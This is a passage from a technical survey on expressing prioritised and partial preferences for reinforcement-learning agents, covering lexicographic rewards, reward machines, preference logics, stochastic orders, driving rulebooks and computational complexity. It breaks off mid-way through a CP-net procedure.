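Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-objective ω-Regular Reinforcement Learning*, construct a scalar reward whose optimum respects lexicographic priority. Each objective is a condition that a finite-state machine can check on an endless run, such as "never enter a dangerous square" or "keep returning to the charger". The designer ranks strategies lexicographically by their probability of meeting each objective.

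The construction works as follows:

1. Write each objective as an automaton, a machine that changes state as it reads the run. The run meets the objective if the automaton makes certain marked moves infinitely often.
2. Add one bit of memory per objective, which switches on when that automaton makes a marked move.
3. Let the agent "cash in" when at least one bit is on. Cashing in switches all the bits off. With a small probability it also ends the run and pays the agent the sum of the weights whose bits were on.

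The agent receives no other reward. Because collecting the reward rarely ends the run, the amount depends almost entirely on which objectives the agent can keep satisfying over the long term.

The least important objective has a weight of 1, and each other weight must be at least 1 + 1/p times the next one down, where p is the smallest non-zero difference between two deterministic strategies' probabilities of meeting an objective. If p is 0.25, weights of 25, 5 and 1 are enough. A strategy whose probability of meeting the first objective is higher by 0.25 gains 6.25 on that objective and can lose at most 6 on the other two. Hahn and colleagues prove that with suitable weights, and a small enough chance of ending the run, the best strategy for the scalar reward is also lexicographically best.

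They tested the method with Q-learning. In one test, a robot moved around a grid of 4 by 7 squares, and each move took it one or two squares with equal probability if there was room. Its three objectives were to patrol one of two pairs of squares forever, to stay out of danger, and to visit a charger at least once. The learned strategies met them with these probabilities:

| Priorities | Patrol | No danger | Charger |
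|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol, then danger, then charger | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Danger, then patrol, then charger | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Patrol first, the other two weighted equally | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

These results match what Hahn and colleagues had calculated to be optimal. In a larger test, the agent spread a virus through a computer network. Swapping the order of its two objectives reduced the probability of meeting one of them from 1 to 0.25.

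The method doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's theorem. The number p exists because there are only finitely many deterministic strategies that depend on the current state and the added memory. Once strategies can randomise, two of them can differ by arbitrarily little, and policies such as D reappear. The reward still has the right optimum but no longer ranks the policies correctly. A designer also can't calculate p without knowing the environment's probabilities. Hahn and colleagues mostly made each weight 10 or 20 times the next and tuned their parameters by hand.

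### What memory adds

The bits in this construction let the reward depend on earlier events. Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed a general device for this purpose, the reward machine, which has finitely many internal states. Each step the agent takes moves the machine from one state to another, and that move determines the reward function for the step.

A reward machine can express the corridor goal. It records which side the robot took in the first corridor and gives a reward of 1 if the robot takes the same side in the second. Always keeping left and always keeping right earn the same return, and the mismatched policies earn nothing. A robot that chooses a side at random in each corridor matches its first choice only half the time, so its expected return is half as large.

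Memory also helps when objectives have different discount factors. Suppose a robot can earn either one point for delivery or two points for energy at every step, with discount factors of 0.9 for delivery and 0.5 for energy. Energy is worth more at the first step (2 against 1) and the second (1 against 0.9), but delivery is worth more at the third (0.81 against 0.5). The robot should then switch to delivery, even though its surroundings haven't changed. Skalse and Abate report that Pitis and colleagues used sums of differently discounted rewards in 2022 to show that the best policy may have to change over time. An ordinary Markovian reward with a fixed discount always has an optimal policy that stays the same over time.

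Aversion to risk can require memory too. A designer might prefer a reliable return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists usually represent such a preference by applying a concave function, such as the square root, to the total. With the square root, the reliable option is worth about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that a designer generally can't represent this preference by choosing another Markovian reward. If the discount factor is at least 0.5, two rewards that order all conceivable trajectories the same way give totals that differ only by a positive scale factor and an added constant.

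The theorem covers every infinite sequence of states and actions, whereas the delivery robot receives its whole reward on arrival and its run then ends. Collision penalties of 20 and 50 can therefore order the robot's finished runs in the same way but lead it to accept different risks, without contradicting the theorem. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that other transformations are possible when the environment allows only some trajectories. They consider this exception less useful because the designer has to know the environment in detail, and the reward may lead to different behaviour in other environments.

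If the reward can depend on the total so far, it can instead equal the increase in the total's square root at each step (ignoring discounting). The same method works for any function of what happens in a single run, but not for a function of expected returns. If the mining company tosses a coin to choose between yields of (3, 0) and (0, 3), the minimum of the expected yields is 1.5, but the expected minimum is 0, because every expedition brings back only one mineral. A reward with memory can express the expected minimum, but not the minimum of the expected yields.

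Other goals depend on what the agent could do. A robot that must "always be able to return to the dock" has to avoid places with no way back, but it never has to return. Skalse and Abate call such goals modal. In any one building, the designer can list the places with no way back and penalise them, but a building with different one-way doors needs a different list. Skalse and Abate prove that an ordinary reward can express a modal goal in each environment separately, but that no single reward can express it in all of them unless the goal doesn't actually depend on the environment.

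### Comparing the alternatives

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways to specify an objective. They call one method at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. They consider only policies, deterministic or randomised, that depend on the current state alone.

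Reward machines can express everything that Markovian rewards can. Beyond that, many of the alternatives have different gaps.

| Ranks policies by | Example of what it can't express |
|---|---|
| Expected discounted reward, with or without a reward machine | A sudden jump in value after a tiny change in policy |
| The probability that a formula of linear temporal logic is true | A strict ranking of three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment |
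| Average reward per step in the long run | A preference that depends only on the start of a run |
| The expected value of any number assigned to each run | "At least a 50% chance of success", with no credit for more |
| Any number assigned to each policy | Some lexicographic orders |
| Any ordering of the policies' vectors of expected returns | A preference between policies that differ only in states they never visit |

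Linear temporal logic describes runs with words such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Suppose a robot patrols forever, and a formula is true if the robot never collides with anything. If the robot's policy carries the same small chance of a collision on every round, the robot will eventually collide with probability 1, so the probability that the formula is true is 0. If the policy carries no chance of a collision, that probability is 1. Ranking policies by this probability therefore puts the safe policy first and ties all the risky ones. A discounted reward can't reproduce this ranking, because the expected return changes continuously with the risk. If all the risky policies had the same return, the safe policy would have that return too. A reward machine has the same limit, because adding memory doesn't remove this continuity.

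The logic has the opposite weakness when nothing is random. A formula is then either true or false of each deterministic policy's run, so it can rank the policies on only two levels. It can't both rank delivering two parcels above delivering one and rank delivering one above delivering none.

The fifth row of the table goes further than Skalse and Abate's theorem. Even a designer who could assign any number to each policy, without calculating it from rewards, couldn't represent some lexicographic orders. Debreu's problem recurs here, with expected returns in place of measured outcomes. A robot that stores probabilities to finite precision has only finitely many policies, so a small enough ε would work in principle. In the earlier example, if q could be as small as one in a million, ε would have to be at most about 0.0000002 just to rank A above D.

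Some of the equivalences in the comparison are less useful than they look. Subramani and colleagues prove that functions of several expected returns can express any numerical ranking based on the probabilities of different runs. But this may require a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state, or 40,000 rewards for 100 states and 4 actions. They also suspect that no algorithm can efficiently optimise objectives in the most expressive formalisms in general, so choosing the most expressive one may not give a designer a usable objective.

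### Optimal policies without a reward

A ranking that no reward can express may still have an optimal policy. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) starts from a ranking of probability distributions over trajectories. It assumes finitely many observations and actions and a fixed number of steps, and lets policies depend on the full history. A policy is optimal if no other policy does better from any history that could occur.

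A complete and transitive ranking doesn't guarantee that such a policy exists. Suppose the designer likes extra stops when the robot is certain to begin its run in the east wing, and dislikes them otherwise. Before the robot knows where it will begin, the best plan has no extra stops. Once it knows it is in the east wing, the best plan has as many as possible, so no policy is best at both points. Colaço Carr and colleagues give a formal example with this structure.

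They show that one more condition, which they call consistency, is sufficient, even without continuity. Consistency means that if B is at least as good as A, then replacing A with B in a lottery doesn't make the lottery worse. This is half of the von Neumann–Morgenstern independence axiom, which also requires the converse.

The proof works backwards from the last step. After each history, the agent chooses the action that leads to the best distribution of trajectories, given the choices already fixed for later steps. Consistency ensures that improving every possible continuation can't make the whole plan worse. The usual equations for finding an optimal policy from rewards are a special case of this procedure.

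Lexicographic priority meets these conditions and also satisfies full independence, but it violates continuity, so no reward can express it. Letting the reward depend on the entire history doesn't help, because continuity concerns how the designer compares lotteries over complete runs.

Another of their examples concerns unacceptable risk. Suppose a designer ranks every plan with some chance of a collision below every plan with none, compares risky plans only by that chance, and compares safe plans by their number of deliveries. If a fault adds the same 1% chance of a collision to two safe plans with different numbers of deliveries, they become equally good. Although this ranking violates independence as well as continuity, it is consistent and an optimal policy still exists.

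These results count against the idea that an agent needs a reward to have a well-defined goal. They don't provide a learning algorithm, and an agent with limited memory may not be able to follow the optimal policy. Colaço Carr and colleagues show that such an agent can follow it only if any histories of the same length that it can't tell apart share an optimal action.

### Incomparable policies

No scalar reward can express incomparability, because any two numbers are comparable. Subramani and colleagues compare 17 formalisms, including some more expressive than scalar reward, but none can express incomparability because all of them produce complete rankings. Colaço Carr and colleagues also assume completeness in their theorem.

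A tie isn't an adequate substitute for leaving two options unranked, because a slight improvement to either option breaks it. Suppose the designer thinks the delivery robot's collision penalty should be between 20 and 50, but can't narrow it further. A penalty of 27.1 makes the shortcut and the detour tie. If the detour then becomes slightly faster, the robot takes it, even though the shortcut is still better under a penalty of 20. To represent the designer's view, the robot would have to keep a scalar reward for every penalty in that range, instead of just one.

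## Preference logics in planners and learning agents

Before a robot can act on a statement such as "safety is better than delivery", someone has to turn it into a way of choosing actions. Researchers have done this in two main ways. Some planners look for a plan or policy that no other beats under the stated preferences. Other systems convert each formula into a number and maximise it, which makes the logic a notation for writing utility functions. Unlike the first approach, this ranks every pair of options, including pairs the designer left unranked.

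### Preferences over plans

Many of these systems describe goals in linear temporal logic, in which each formula is either true or false of a whole run. For example, "eventually D" is true if the robot delivers the parcel at some point, and "always S" is true if it never has a collision.

*Planning with Preferences using Logic Programming* (Son and Pontelli, 2005) uses these operators in a language for ranking plans. A "basic desire" is a temporal formula, and a plan that satisfies it is better than one that doesn't. A user can list several desires in order of importance as φ₁ ◁ φ₂ ◁ φ₃, and the planner compares two plans on the first desire where they differ, as with a priority base. In one example, somebody travelling from home to school wants both the cheapest and the fastest transport. Walking is better than calling a taxi under cost ◁ time, but worse under time ◁ cost.

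Users can also combine two rankings without putting either one first. Under Ψ₁ | Ψ₂, a plan is preferred to another if it is better on at least one ranking and at least ties on the other. Under Ψ₁ & Ψ₂, it must be better on both. If a flight is better on comfort and a bus is better on cost, neither operator ranks one above the other, and the planner can return either one as long as no third plan beats it.

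Son and Pontelli translate the planning problem into a logic program whose solutions correspond to the plans that reach the goal. The preferences only select among those plans, so a traveller who wants coffee on the way but has no money still gets to school. The language defines the best plans without numbers, but it also has no probabilities, so it can't distinguish a plan that usually works from one that rarely does.

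### From goals to a preference automaton

Kulkarni and Fu (2022), in *Opportunistic Qualitative Planning in Stochastic Systems with Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives*, rank temporal goals for an agent in an MDP. Their example is a cleaning robot with a limited battery on a 5 × 5 grid. In one version, its designer prefers visiting region B to visiting A, prefers both D and F to B, and is indifferent between B and C. Since either B or C will do, Kulkarni and Fu replace them with the single goal "B or C". Every remaining pair of goals is then either strictly ranked or, like D and F, incomparable.

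A run can meet several goals, so the planner needs a rule for comparing sets of goals. Kulkarni and Fu keep only the most preferred goals that each run meets. One run is better than another if at least one of its remaining goals is strictly better than one of the other run's, and none is strictly worse.

This rule allows cycles. Suppose the designer prefers room 1 to room 2, room 3 to room 4, and room 5 to room 6, and ranks no other pairs. Run X visits rooms 1 and 6, run Y visits rooms 3 and 2, and run Z visits rooms 5 and 4. Then X ≻ Y because of rooms 1 and 2, Y ≻ Z because of rooms 3 and 4, and Z ≻ X because of rooms 5 and 6.

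In *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments*, Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu (2024) use a stricter rule. Run x is at least as good as run y if each of x's most preferred goals is at least as good as one of y's. They prove that this relation is transitive. It leaves X, Y and Z incomparable.

The new rule also has odd consequences when a run can meet more than one goal. If the delivery robot's designer hasn't ranked D and E, the rule, taken literally, makes a run that only delivers the parcel strictly better than one that also saves battery, because the second run's list contains E, which is not at least as good as D. If the designer ranks D above E, the two runs tie, and the robot has no reason to save battery once it has delivered. The designer can avoid both problems by writing the goals so that each run meets exactly one, for example "both", "only D", "only E" and "neither".

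The planner then builds a preference automaton:

1. For each goal, it builds an automaton that reads the run and finishes in an accepting state if the run meets the goal.
2. It runs these automata side by side. Their joint state shows which goals the run would meet if it ended there.
3. It groups the joint states that have the same most preferred goals, and draws an arrow from each group to every better one.
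4. It adds the joint state to the robot's own state, so that the final state of a run shows how good the run was.

After step 4, the only relevant property of a policy is its probability of ending in each group. Kulkarni and Fu consider only whether each probability is zero, positive or one. Their robot looks for ways to reach a better outcome than the one it can currently achieve, either with positive probability or with certainty. This planner is fully qualitative and needs no weights, but when it looks for a positive probability, it treats a 1% chance of improvement the same as a 99% chance.

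### Comparing policies by stochastic orders

Rahmani and colleagues use the probabilities directly, without asking the designer for utilities. One of their small examples fits the delivery robot. Suppose every run is safe, so that 111 is best and 100 is worst, and the designer hasn't ranked 110 (delivered, low battery) against 101 (undelivered, battery saved). The robot has two policies.

| Policy | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 |
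|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 0% | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Concentrated | 30% | 20% | 0% | 50% |

A stochastic order compares policies by their chances of ending in certain sets of outcomes. One policy dominates another if its chance is at least as high for every set and higher for at least one. Rahmani and colleagues consider three such orders, whose names have nothing to do with strict and weak preference:

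- The **strong** order uses every set that is closed upwards, meaning that if an outcome is in the set, so is everything better.
- The **weak** order uses one set for each outcome x, containing x and everything at least as good.
- The **weak\*** order also uses one set for each x, containing everything except x and the outcomes that x is at least as good as.

Leaving out the empty set and the set of all outcomes, on which policies can't differ, four sets remain.

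| Set | Spread | Concentrated | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| {111} | 0% | 30% | strong, weak |
| {111, 110} | 50% | 50% | all three |
| {111, 101} | 30% | 30% | all three |
| {111, 110, 101} | 80% | 50% | strong, weak\* |

The weak order ranks Concentrated above Spread because it counts the chance of the best outcome but not the chance of avoiding the worst. The weak\* order ranks Spread higher for the opposite reason. The strong order counts both chances, so the two policies are incomparable.

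The strong order is the most cautious of the three. It ranks one policy at least as high as another only if every utility function consistent with the designer's ranking does too. In this example, Spread has the higher expected utility if 110 and 101 are almost as good as 111, but Concentrated does if they are barely better than 100.

Both policies deliver the parcel in 50% of runs and save battery in 30%, so even a vector reward with one component per objective would score them equally. They differ only in how often both successes happen in the same run. In this example, using the weak order amounts to assuming that a delivery and a saved battery are worth at least as much together as the sum of their separate values, while using weak\* amounts to assuming that they are worth at most that sum. A designer who chooses one of these orders because it settles more cases has therefore made a judgement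 about utilities that isn't in any of the preference statements.

Stochastic orders are a good answer to the objection that preference logic can't handle probability. Unlike preference lifting, they distinguish a 1% chance of a bad outcome from a 99% chance. When the designer has ranked all the outcomes, the three orders rank policies the same way. But even then, they leave two policies unranked if one has a higher chance of the best outcome and the other has a lower chance of the worst. They therefore don't settle the original choice between the shortcut, which may end in 111 or 011, and the detour, which always ends in 110.

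### How much the garden robot leaves undecided

Rahmani and colleagues tested their method in a simulated garden, where a robot bee pollinates tulips, daisies and orchids. The owner ranks four outcomes:

- p1, the best, is to pollinate tulips first and then at least one other kind of flower.
- p2 is to pollinate two kinds, starting with daisies or orchids.
- p3 is to pollinate only tulips. The owner hasn't ranked it against p2.
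- p4, the worst, is to pollinate only daisies, only orchids or nothing.

The bee can fly for 12 time steps. It can't pollinate in the rain, and it has to hide whenever a wandering bird enters its cell.

The planner treats the probability of ending in each set as a separate objective. Under the weak order, these are the probabilities of p1, of "p1 or p2" and of "p1 or p3". Rahmani and colleagues prove that any Pareto-optimal policy for these objectives is undominated under the chosen stochastic order. To find such policies, they drew 1,000 random weight vectors for each order and maximised the weighted sum of the objectives for each vector. As the theorem predicts, none of the resulting policies dominated another. The experiment shows that the construction works, but not whether it works better than an ordinary reward, because they didn't compare the planner with a rival method.

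Three of the policies for the weak order show how much choice remains.

| Weights on p1, "p1 or p2", "p1 or p3" | p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.141, 0.541, 0.318 | 6.8% | 80.6% | 11.9% | 0.7% |
| 0.207, 0.484, 0.309 | 20.1% | 35.7% | 43.2% | 1.0% |
| 0.428, 0.223, 0.349 | 23.9% | 1.1% | 74.1% | 0.9% |

All three are acceptable under the owner's ranking, although the chance of p2 varies from 1% to 81%. Even a weight of 0.742 on p1 alone didn't raise its probability above 25%, because p1 takes at least 12 steps and any delay from rain or the bird makes it impossible.

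The planner converts the logic into numbers before it solves for a policy. Each set of weights gives every outcome a utility. In the last row, p1 is worth the sum of all three weights, which is 1, while p2 is worth 0.223, p3 0.349 and p4 0. The bee maximises an ordinary scalar reward that it receives at the end of the run. The logic still constrains that reward, because no set of positive weights can reverse a preference that the owner stated. But the ranking of p2 and p3 depended on the random weights, and the owner would have to look through the resulting policies to choose between them.

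Weights that look neutral can also lead to very different behaviour when the environment changes. With equal weights under the weak order, a bee that always moved where it intended achieved p3 in 69.9% of runs and p2 in 5.3%. When the intended move succeeded only 70% of the time, p3 fell to 12.0% and p2 rose to 82.1%. The choice of order also affected the less reliable bee, which achieved p1 in 0.8% of runs and p4 in 5.1% under the weak order, but never achieved p1 and achieved p4 in 4.0% under weak\*.

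### Replacing weights with formulas

Other researchers accept from the start that the agent will maximise a number, and use logic to make that number easier to specify. Nottingham, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2021), in *Using Logical Specifications of Objectives in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, wanted users to be able to give a trained agent a new combination of objectives without retraining it. At each step the agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 for each objective, and a formula combines these rewards:

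- oₙ is the reward for objective n, and ¬oₙ is 1 minus that reward.
- oₙ ≥ c is 1 if the reward is at least c, and 0 otherwise. There is a matching formula with ≤.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger.

A cleaning robot might have one reward that measures the fraction of the house it has dusted and another that measures the fraction it has swept. The formula "dusted ≥ 0.5 and swept" has a value of 0 until half the house is dusted, and after that it equals the fraction swept. The user doesn't have to guess which weights would produce this behaviour.

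The agent uses deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the values. A second network takes the formula as a string of symbols and passes a summary to the first. Nottingham and colleagues generated 50,000 formulas for training on a 12 × 12 grid, where the objectives were to stay on a road, avoid hazards and move to the right. They tested the agent on 100 new formulas and compared it with separate agents, each trained on only one of the 100.

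The general agent performed almost as well as these specialists with the same amount of experience. It learned faster and more consistently when training started with short formulas and gradually added longer ones. The gap between it and the specialists grew on larger grids and with more objectives. Nottingham and colleagues report the scores only as graphs. In one learned policy they show, the agent was told to reach either the far left or the far right of the grid. It behaved sensibly near the edges but sometimes went in circles in the middle until a random move broke the loop.

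In another test, where the task was to maximise some of the objectives together, the agent did about as well as one trained on weights. Nottingham and colleagues treat "o2 and o3" as equivalent to weights of 0, 1 and 1, but "and" takes the smaller of the two rewards, while equal weights add them. Rewards of 0.5 and 0.5 therefore rank above 1 and 0.1 under "and", but below them under equal weights.

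The language cannot express that one objective matters more than another. For the delivery robot, "S and (D or E)" is worth 1 in 111, 110 and 101, and 0 in the other five outcomes, so it ties 100 with 011. The formula also produces a scalar Markovian reward at every step, with the limits that follow. If a robot can only dust or sweep at any one time, and gets a reward only for what it is doing at that moment, "dust and sweep" is worth 0 at every step, even if the robot spends half its time on each.

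### Fulfillment Priority Logic

*Closing the intent-to-behavior gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic* (El Mabsout, Abdelgawad and Mancuso, 2025) avoids this problem by applying the formula to long-run values instead of rewards at single steps. Each objective has a "fulfilment" between 0 and 1. Multiplying an objective's expected return by 1 − γ keeps its long-run value in the same range, so a robot that spends half its time dusting and half sweeping has a fulfilment of about 0.5 on each.

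The logic combines these values with a power mean:

Mₚ(x₁, …, xₙ) = ((x₁ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. With p = 0, defined as a limit, it is the geometric mean, and as p falls further it approaches the minimum. If safety has a fulfilment of 0.9 and battery 0.4, the average is 0.65, the geometric mean is 0.6 and the minimum is 0.4. A lower p therefore gives the agent more reason to improve its worst objective. The logic has four operators:

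- φ ∧ₚ ψ ("and") is the power mean of the two values, with p at most 0.
- ¬φ ("not") is 1 minus the value of φ.
- φ ∨ₚ ψ ("or") is ¬(¬φ ∧ₚ ¬ψ).
- [φ]_δ lowers the priority of φ. For a positive δ, its value is (φ + δ) / (1 + δ).

The last operator makes an objective look better fulfilled than it is, so that the agent attends to the others first. With the formula S ∧₀ [E]₀.₅, a small gain in safety is worth more than an equal gain in battery as long as safety is less than 0.5 above battery. El Mabsout and colleagues call this a form of lexicographic ordering, but it gives safety only limited priority, because a large enough gain in battery can outweigh a loss of safety. A policy with safety of 0.9 and battery of 0.1 scores 0.6, while one with safety of 0.4 and battery of 1 scores about 0.63, so the robot would give up more than half its safety for a full battery.

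When the overall score is high, the logic guarantees a minimum fulfilment for every objective. With n objectives and an overall score of y, no fulfilment can be lower than (n(yᵖ − 1) + 1)^(1/p). For two objectives, p = −2 and a score of 0.9, El Mabsout and colleagues state a minimum of 0.38, but their formula gives about 0.83, so the guarantee is stronger than they claim. It weakens quickly at lower scores. With two objectives under the geometric mean, a score of 0.6 guarantees only 0.36.

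The learning algorithm, Balanced Policy Gradient, trains two neural networks. One estimates the long-run fulfilment of each objective separately. The other chooses actions, and training adjusts it to raise the formula's value on those estimates. Overestimates are especially harmful because an objective that looks fulfilled loses priority. The algorithm therefore also pulls its estimates towards the fulfilment recorded in earlier runs. In a test with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, this reduced the average error from 0.627 to 0.146.

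El Mabsout and colleagues compared Balanced Policy Gradient with four other algorithms on standard simulated control tasks, using ten random seeds. The four included DDPG, which Balanced Policy Gradient extends, and CrossQ, which learns from relatively little experience. They scored every agent on the task's original scalar reward, although their own had trained on a formula.

| Task and target reward | Balanced Policy Gradient | CrossQ | DDPG |
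|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, 200 | 20,000 steps | 36,000 steps | 128,000 steps |
| Hopper, 2,000 | 27,400 steps | 66,600 steps | 154,400 steps |

El Mabsout and colleagues' algorithm also needed 51% fewer steps than CrossQ to balance a pendulum. Their main claim is that it improves sample efficiency by up to 500% over Soft Actor-Critic, whose step counts they report only in a chart. They acknowledge that their algorithm reaches a lower final performance if training continues long enough.

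They also trained agents on Hopper for 48,000 steps. The average reward was about 2,289 with the logic and 750 without it. Agents without the logic often earned about 1,000 by standing still, since the original reward includes a bonus for staying upright. The formula gave this behaviour a fulfilment of only 0.000038, because it requires every part of the robot's body to move forward.

That result may not be due to the logic alone, because the designer also gave the agent a more detailed description of hopping. The original reward measures one forward speed, while the formula has a separate objective for the speed of each limb. The benchmarks mostly measure how fast agents learn, and don't test whether they respect the stated priorities when objectives conflict. Every formula in the logic gives every policy a number, so it can't leave two policies unranked. But the number isn't a weighted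 sum, and it may rank policies in ways that no scalar Markovian reward can.

### Rulebooks for automated driving

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) presents a partial ranking developed at the company nuTonomy for use in self-driving cars. Each rule measures how badly a trajectory violates a requirement, with 0 for full compliance. A speed-limit rule might measure the time spent above 45 km/h, and a rule against harming people might measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. No trajectory is ruled out entirely, so the ranking can still favor slowing down when a car can't avoid a collision.

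A rulebook is a set of rules with a priority order that may leave some pairs of rules unranked. Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if, for every rule that x violates more than y, there is a higher-priority rule that x violates less. Censi and colleagues prove that this relation is transitive. If the priority order ranks every pair of rules without ties, the relation is the lexicographic order.

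In one example, a car approaches an obstacle and has four options. It can stay behind the obstacle (a), squeeze past within its lane (b), cross the lane boundary to leave more room (c), or do the same on a longer path (d). The rule against being blocked ranks first and the rule for short paths ranks last. Between them are "stay in the lane" and "keep clear of obstacles", which are not ranked against each other. As a result, b is better than a, and c is better than d, which is better than a, but b is incomparable to both c and d.

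Censi and colleagues regard these gaps as useful, because a national regulator could write a general rulebook and leave the details to others. They define three ways to fill in the details:

- Add a priority between two rules. Putting lane-keeping above clearance gives b ≻ c ≻ d ≻ a, and the reverse gives c ≻ d ≻ b ≻ a.
- Merge rules of equal rank into one, for example by a weighted sum.
- Add a new rule below all the others.

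"Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks" proves that none of the operations it allows on a rulebook reverses a strict preference the rulebook already implies. Adding a rule above existing ones can reverse such a preference, so a city that wants a new safety rule near the top has to check which preferences it changes.

The developers keep ranking the rules until the order is complete, and then the car's motion planner looks for the trajectory that violates them least. The order is partial only while people are writing it, so the planner can compare any two trajectories. It also needs no weights between rules of different rank.

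Censi and colleagues demonstrated this with a car that couldn't avoid a collision, as other vehicles approached at 1 metre per second. The car chose one trajectory when all collisions counted equally, and another when avoiding collisions that would be its own fault had higher priority. This shows that priorities change behaviour, but it doesn't compare the method with another. The example also shows the danger of absolute priority. If avoiding at-fault collisions always comes first, the car prefers a severe crash that somebody else causes to a light scrape that it causes itself.

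*Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) avoids incomparable rules by sorting all rules into classes and putting the classes in a total order. When two trajectories both violate rules in the highest class, the better one is the one whose worst violation in that class is smaller.

*Lexicographic Descent* (2024) converts a completely ordered rulebook into one weighted function, so that a planner can use gradients. A parameter k controls the weights, and as k grows, the lower-priority rules become negligible. For any two decisions, a large enough k gives the right order, but one fixed k may not work for every pair if violations can differ by arbitrarily small amounts. The small weight ε on a lower-priority reward has the same limitation.

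A fixed priority order may also be wrong in some situations. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for automated driving, sorts rules into groups such as safety, road compliance and passenger comfort, and lets their order change with the context. For an ambulance on duty, making progress can come before road compliance, so it may briefly drive against traffic.

*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) and *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) extend rulebooks to uncertain outcomes. Both keep the distinction between rules of equal rank and incomparable rules, and the first gives the safety of property and the safety of animals as an example of incomparability. Both also describe ordinary weighted sums as the special case in which all rules have equal rank, but that is true only after somebody merges the rules and chooses weights. Under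 the original definition, when all rules have equal rank, one trajectory ranks above another only if it Pareto-dominates it.

Uncertainty also makes absolute priority a problem again. If a car compared trajectories by their expected violation of each rule and ranked the rule against collisions first, even a tiny reduction in expected collision harm would outweigh all the lower-ranked traffic rules.

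## What each approach costs to compute

The garden bee had four outcomes to rank, and the delivery robot had eight. Each additional yes-or-no feature doubles the number. If the robot's designer cares about 30 features, such as whether it used the lift or disturbed a meeting, there are 2³⁰ outcomes, or about 1.07 billion, which is too many for anyone to list in order. The designer has to describe the ranking indirectly and leave the robot to work out the rest.

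Each approach involves four separate tasks: writing down the preferences, comparing two outcomes, finding the best outcome, and finding the best policy when actions have uncertain results. An approach can require little computation for one task and a great deal for another.

Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length n of the input. A problem is in P if some algorithm always solves it in polynomial time, meaning in at most a fixed power of n steps, such as n². As n goes from 30 to 60, n² grows from 900 to 3,600, while 2ⁿ grows from 1.07 billion to about 10¹⁸. A problem is in NP if an algorithm can check a proposed proof of a "yes" answer in polynomial time, even if finding the proof takes much longer. The class coNP is the same for "no" answers. PSPACE limits memory instead of time, so an algorithm may run for 2ⁿ steps as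 long as the memory it uses stays within a fixed power of n.

PSPACE contains NP, which contains P. Most researchers believe that each larger class includes harder problems, but nobody has proved it. A problem is "complete" for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it. It is called "hard" for the class if only the second condition is known to hold.

### Writing the ranking down

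A weighted sum of 30 features needs 30 numbers, and a priority list needs the 30 features in order. Weights that reproduce the priority list run from 1 to 2²⁹, or 536,870,912, but a computer can store all 30 in 465 bits.

A CP-net needs a table for each feature, with one row for every combination of values of the feature's parents, which are the features it depends on. With at most three parents per feature, a table has at most 8 rows and the whole network at most 240. With ten parents, a single table has 1,024 rows. *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2008) lets the designer write rules instead, which can be exponentially shorter. For example, the rule "go slowly if any of the ten sensors reports a fault, and otherwise go fast" replaces all 1,024 rows.

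Coste-Marquis, Lang and colleagues (2004), in *Expressive Power and Succinctness of Propositional Languages for Preference Representation*, compared eight languages in which a designer states goals as logical formulas. They first asked which rankings each language can express when the formulas can be any length.

| Language | How it compares outcomes | Rankings it can express |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted goals | Total weight of the goals missed | Every complete one |
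| Distance to goals | As above, but each miss counts more if more features would have to change to meet the goal | Every complete one |
| Priorities, first miss | Most important level with a missed goal | Every complete one |
| Priorities, counting | Number of goals met, at the first level where the numbers differ | Every complete one |
| Priorities, no trade-offs | At the first level where they differ, the better outcome meets every goal the other meets, and more | Every one, complete or not |
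| Ceteris paribus statements | Chains of stated preferences | Every one, complete or not |
| Conditional goals ("if C, ideally G"), completed by a fixed procedure | Most important level with a missed goal, where more specific conditions matter more | Every complete one |
| Conditional goals, nothing added | Only what the goals imply | Not even every complete one |

The languages differ much more in description length. Thirty weights or 30 priorities are enough to rank all 1.07 billion outcomes without ties. The "first miss" rule produces at most one more rank than it has levels, so it would need over a billion levels.

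Other rankings are more compact in other languages. Suppose each outcome ties with its mirror image, in which every feature has the opposite value, and the designer leaves all other pairs unranked. Under "no trade-offs", 58 goals of equal priority can express this ranking. For each of the 29 features after the first, one goal is that it matches the first feature and another is that it doesn't. Coste-Marquis and colleagues show that ceteris paribus statements cannot describe this ranking compactly. They conclude that none of the eight languages is the most compact for every ranking.

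Ceteris paribus ("all else equal") clauses also keep descriptions short. *From Preference Logics to Preference Languages, and Back* (Bienvenu, Lang and Wilson, 2010) proves that without them, a designer sometimes has to list every case separately. For example, if there are 30 yes-or-no features, the designer would need at least 2²⁹ statements to say that having a particular feature is better than not having it when the other 29 are equal.

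### Finding the best outcome

In a CP-net without cycles, finding the best outcome takes one sweep. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2004), in *CP-nets*, describe the procedure:

1. Put the features in an order where parents always come before the features that depend on them.
2. Give the first feature its preferred value.
3. For each later feature, find the table row that matches the values already chosen for its parents, and take the preferred value in that row.

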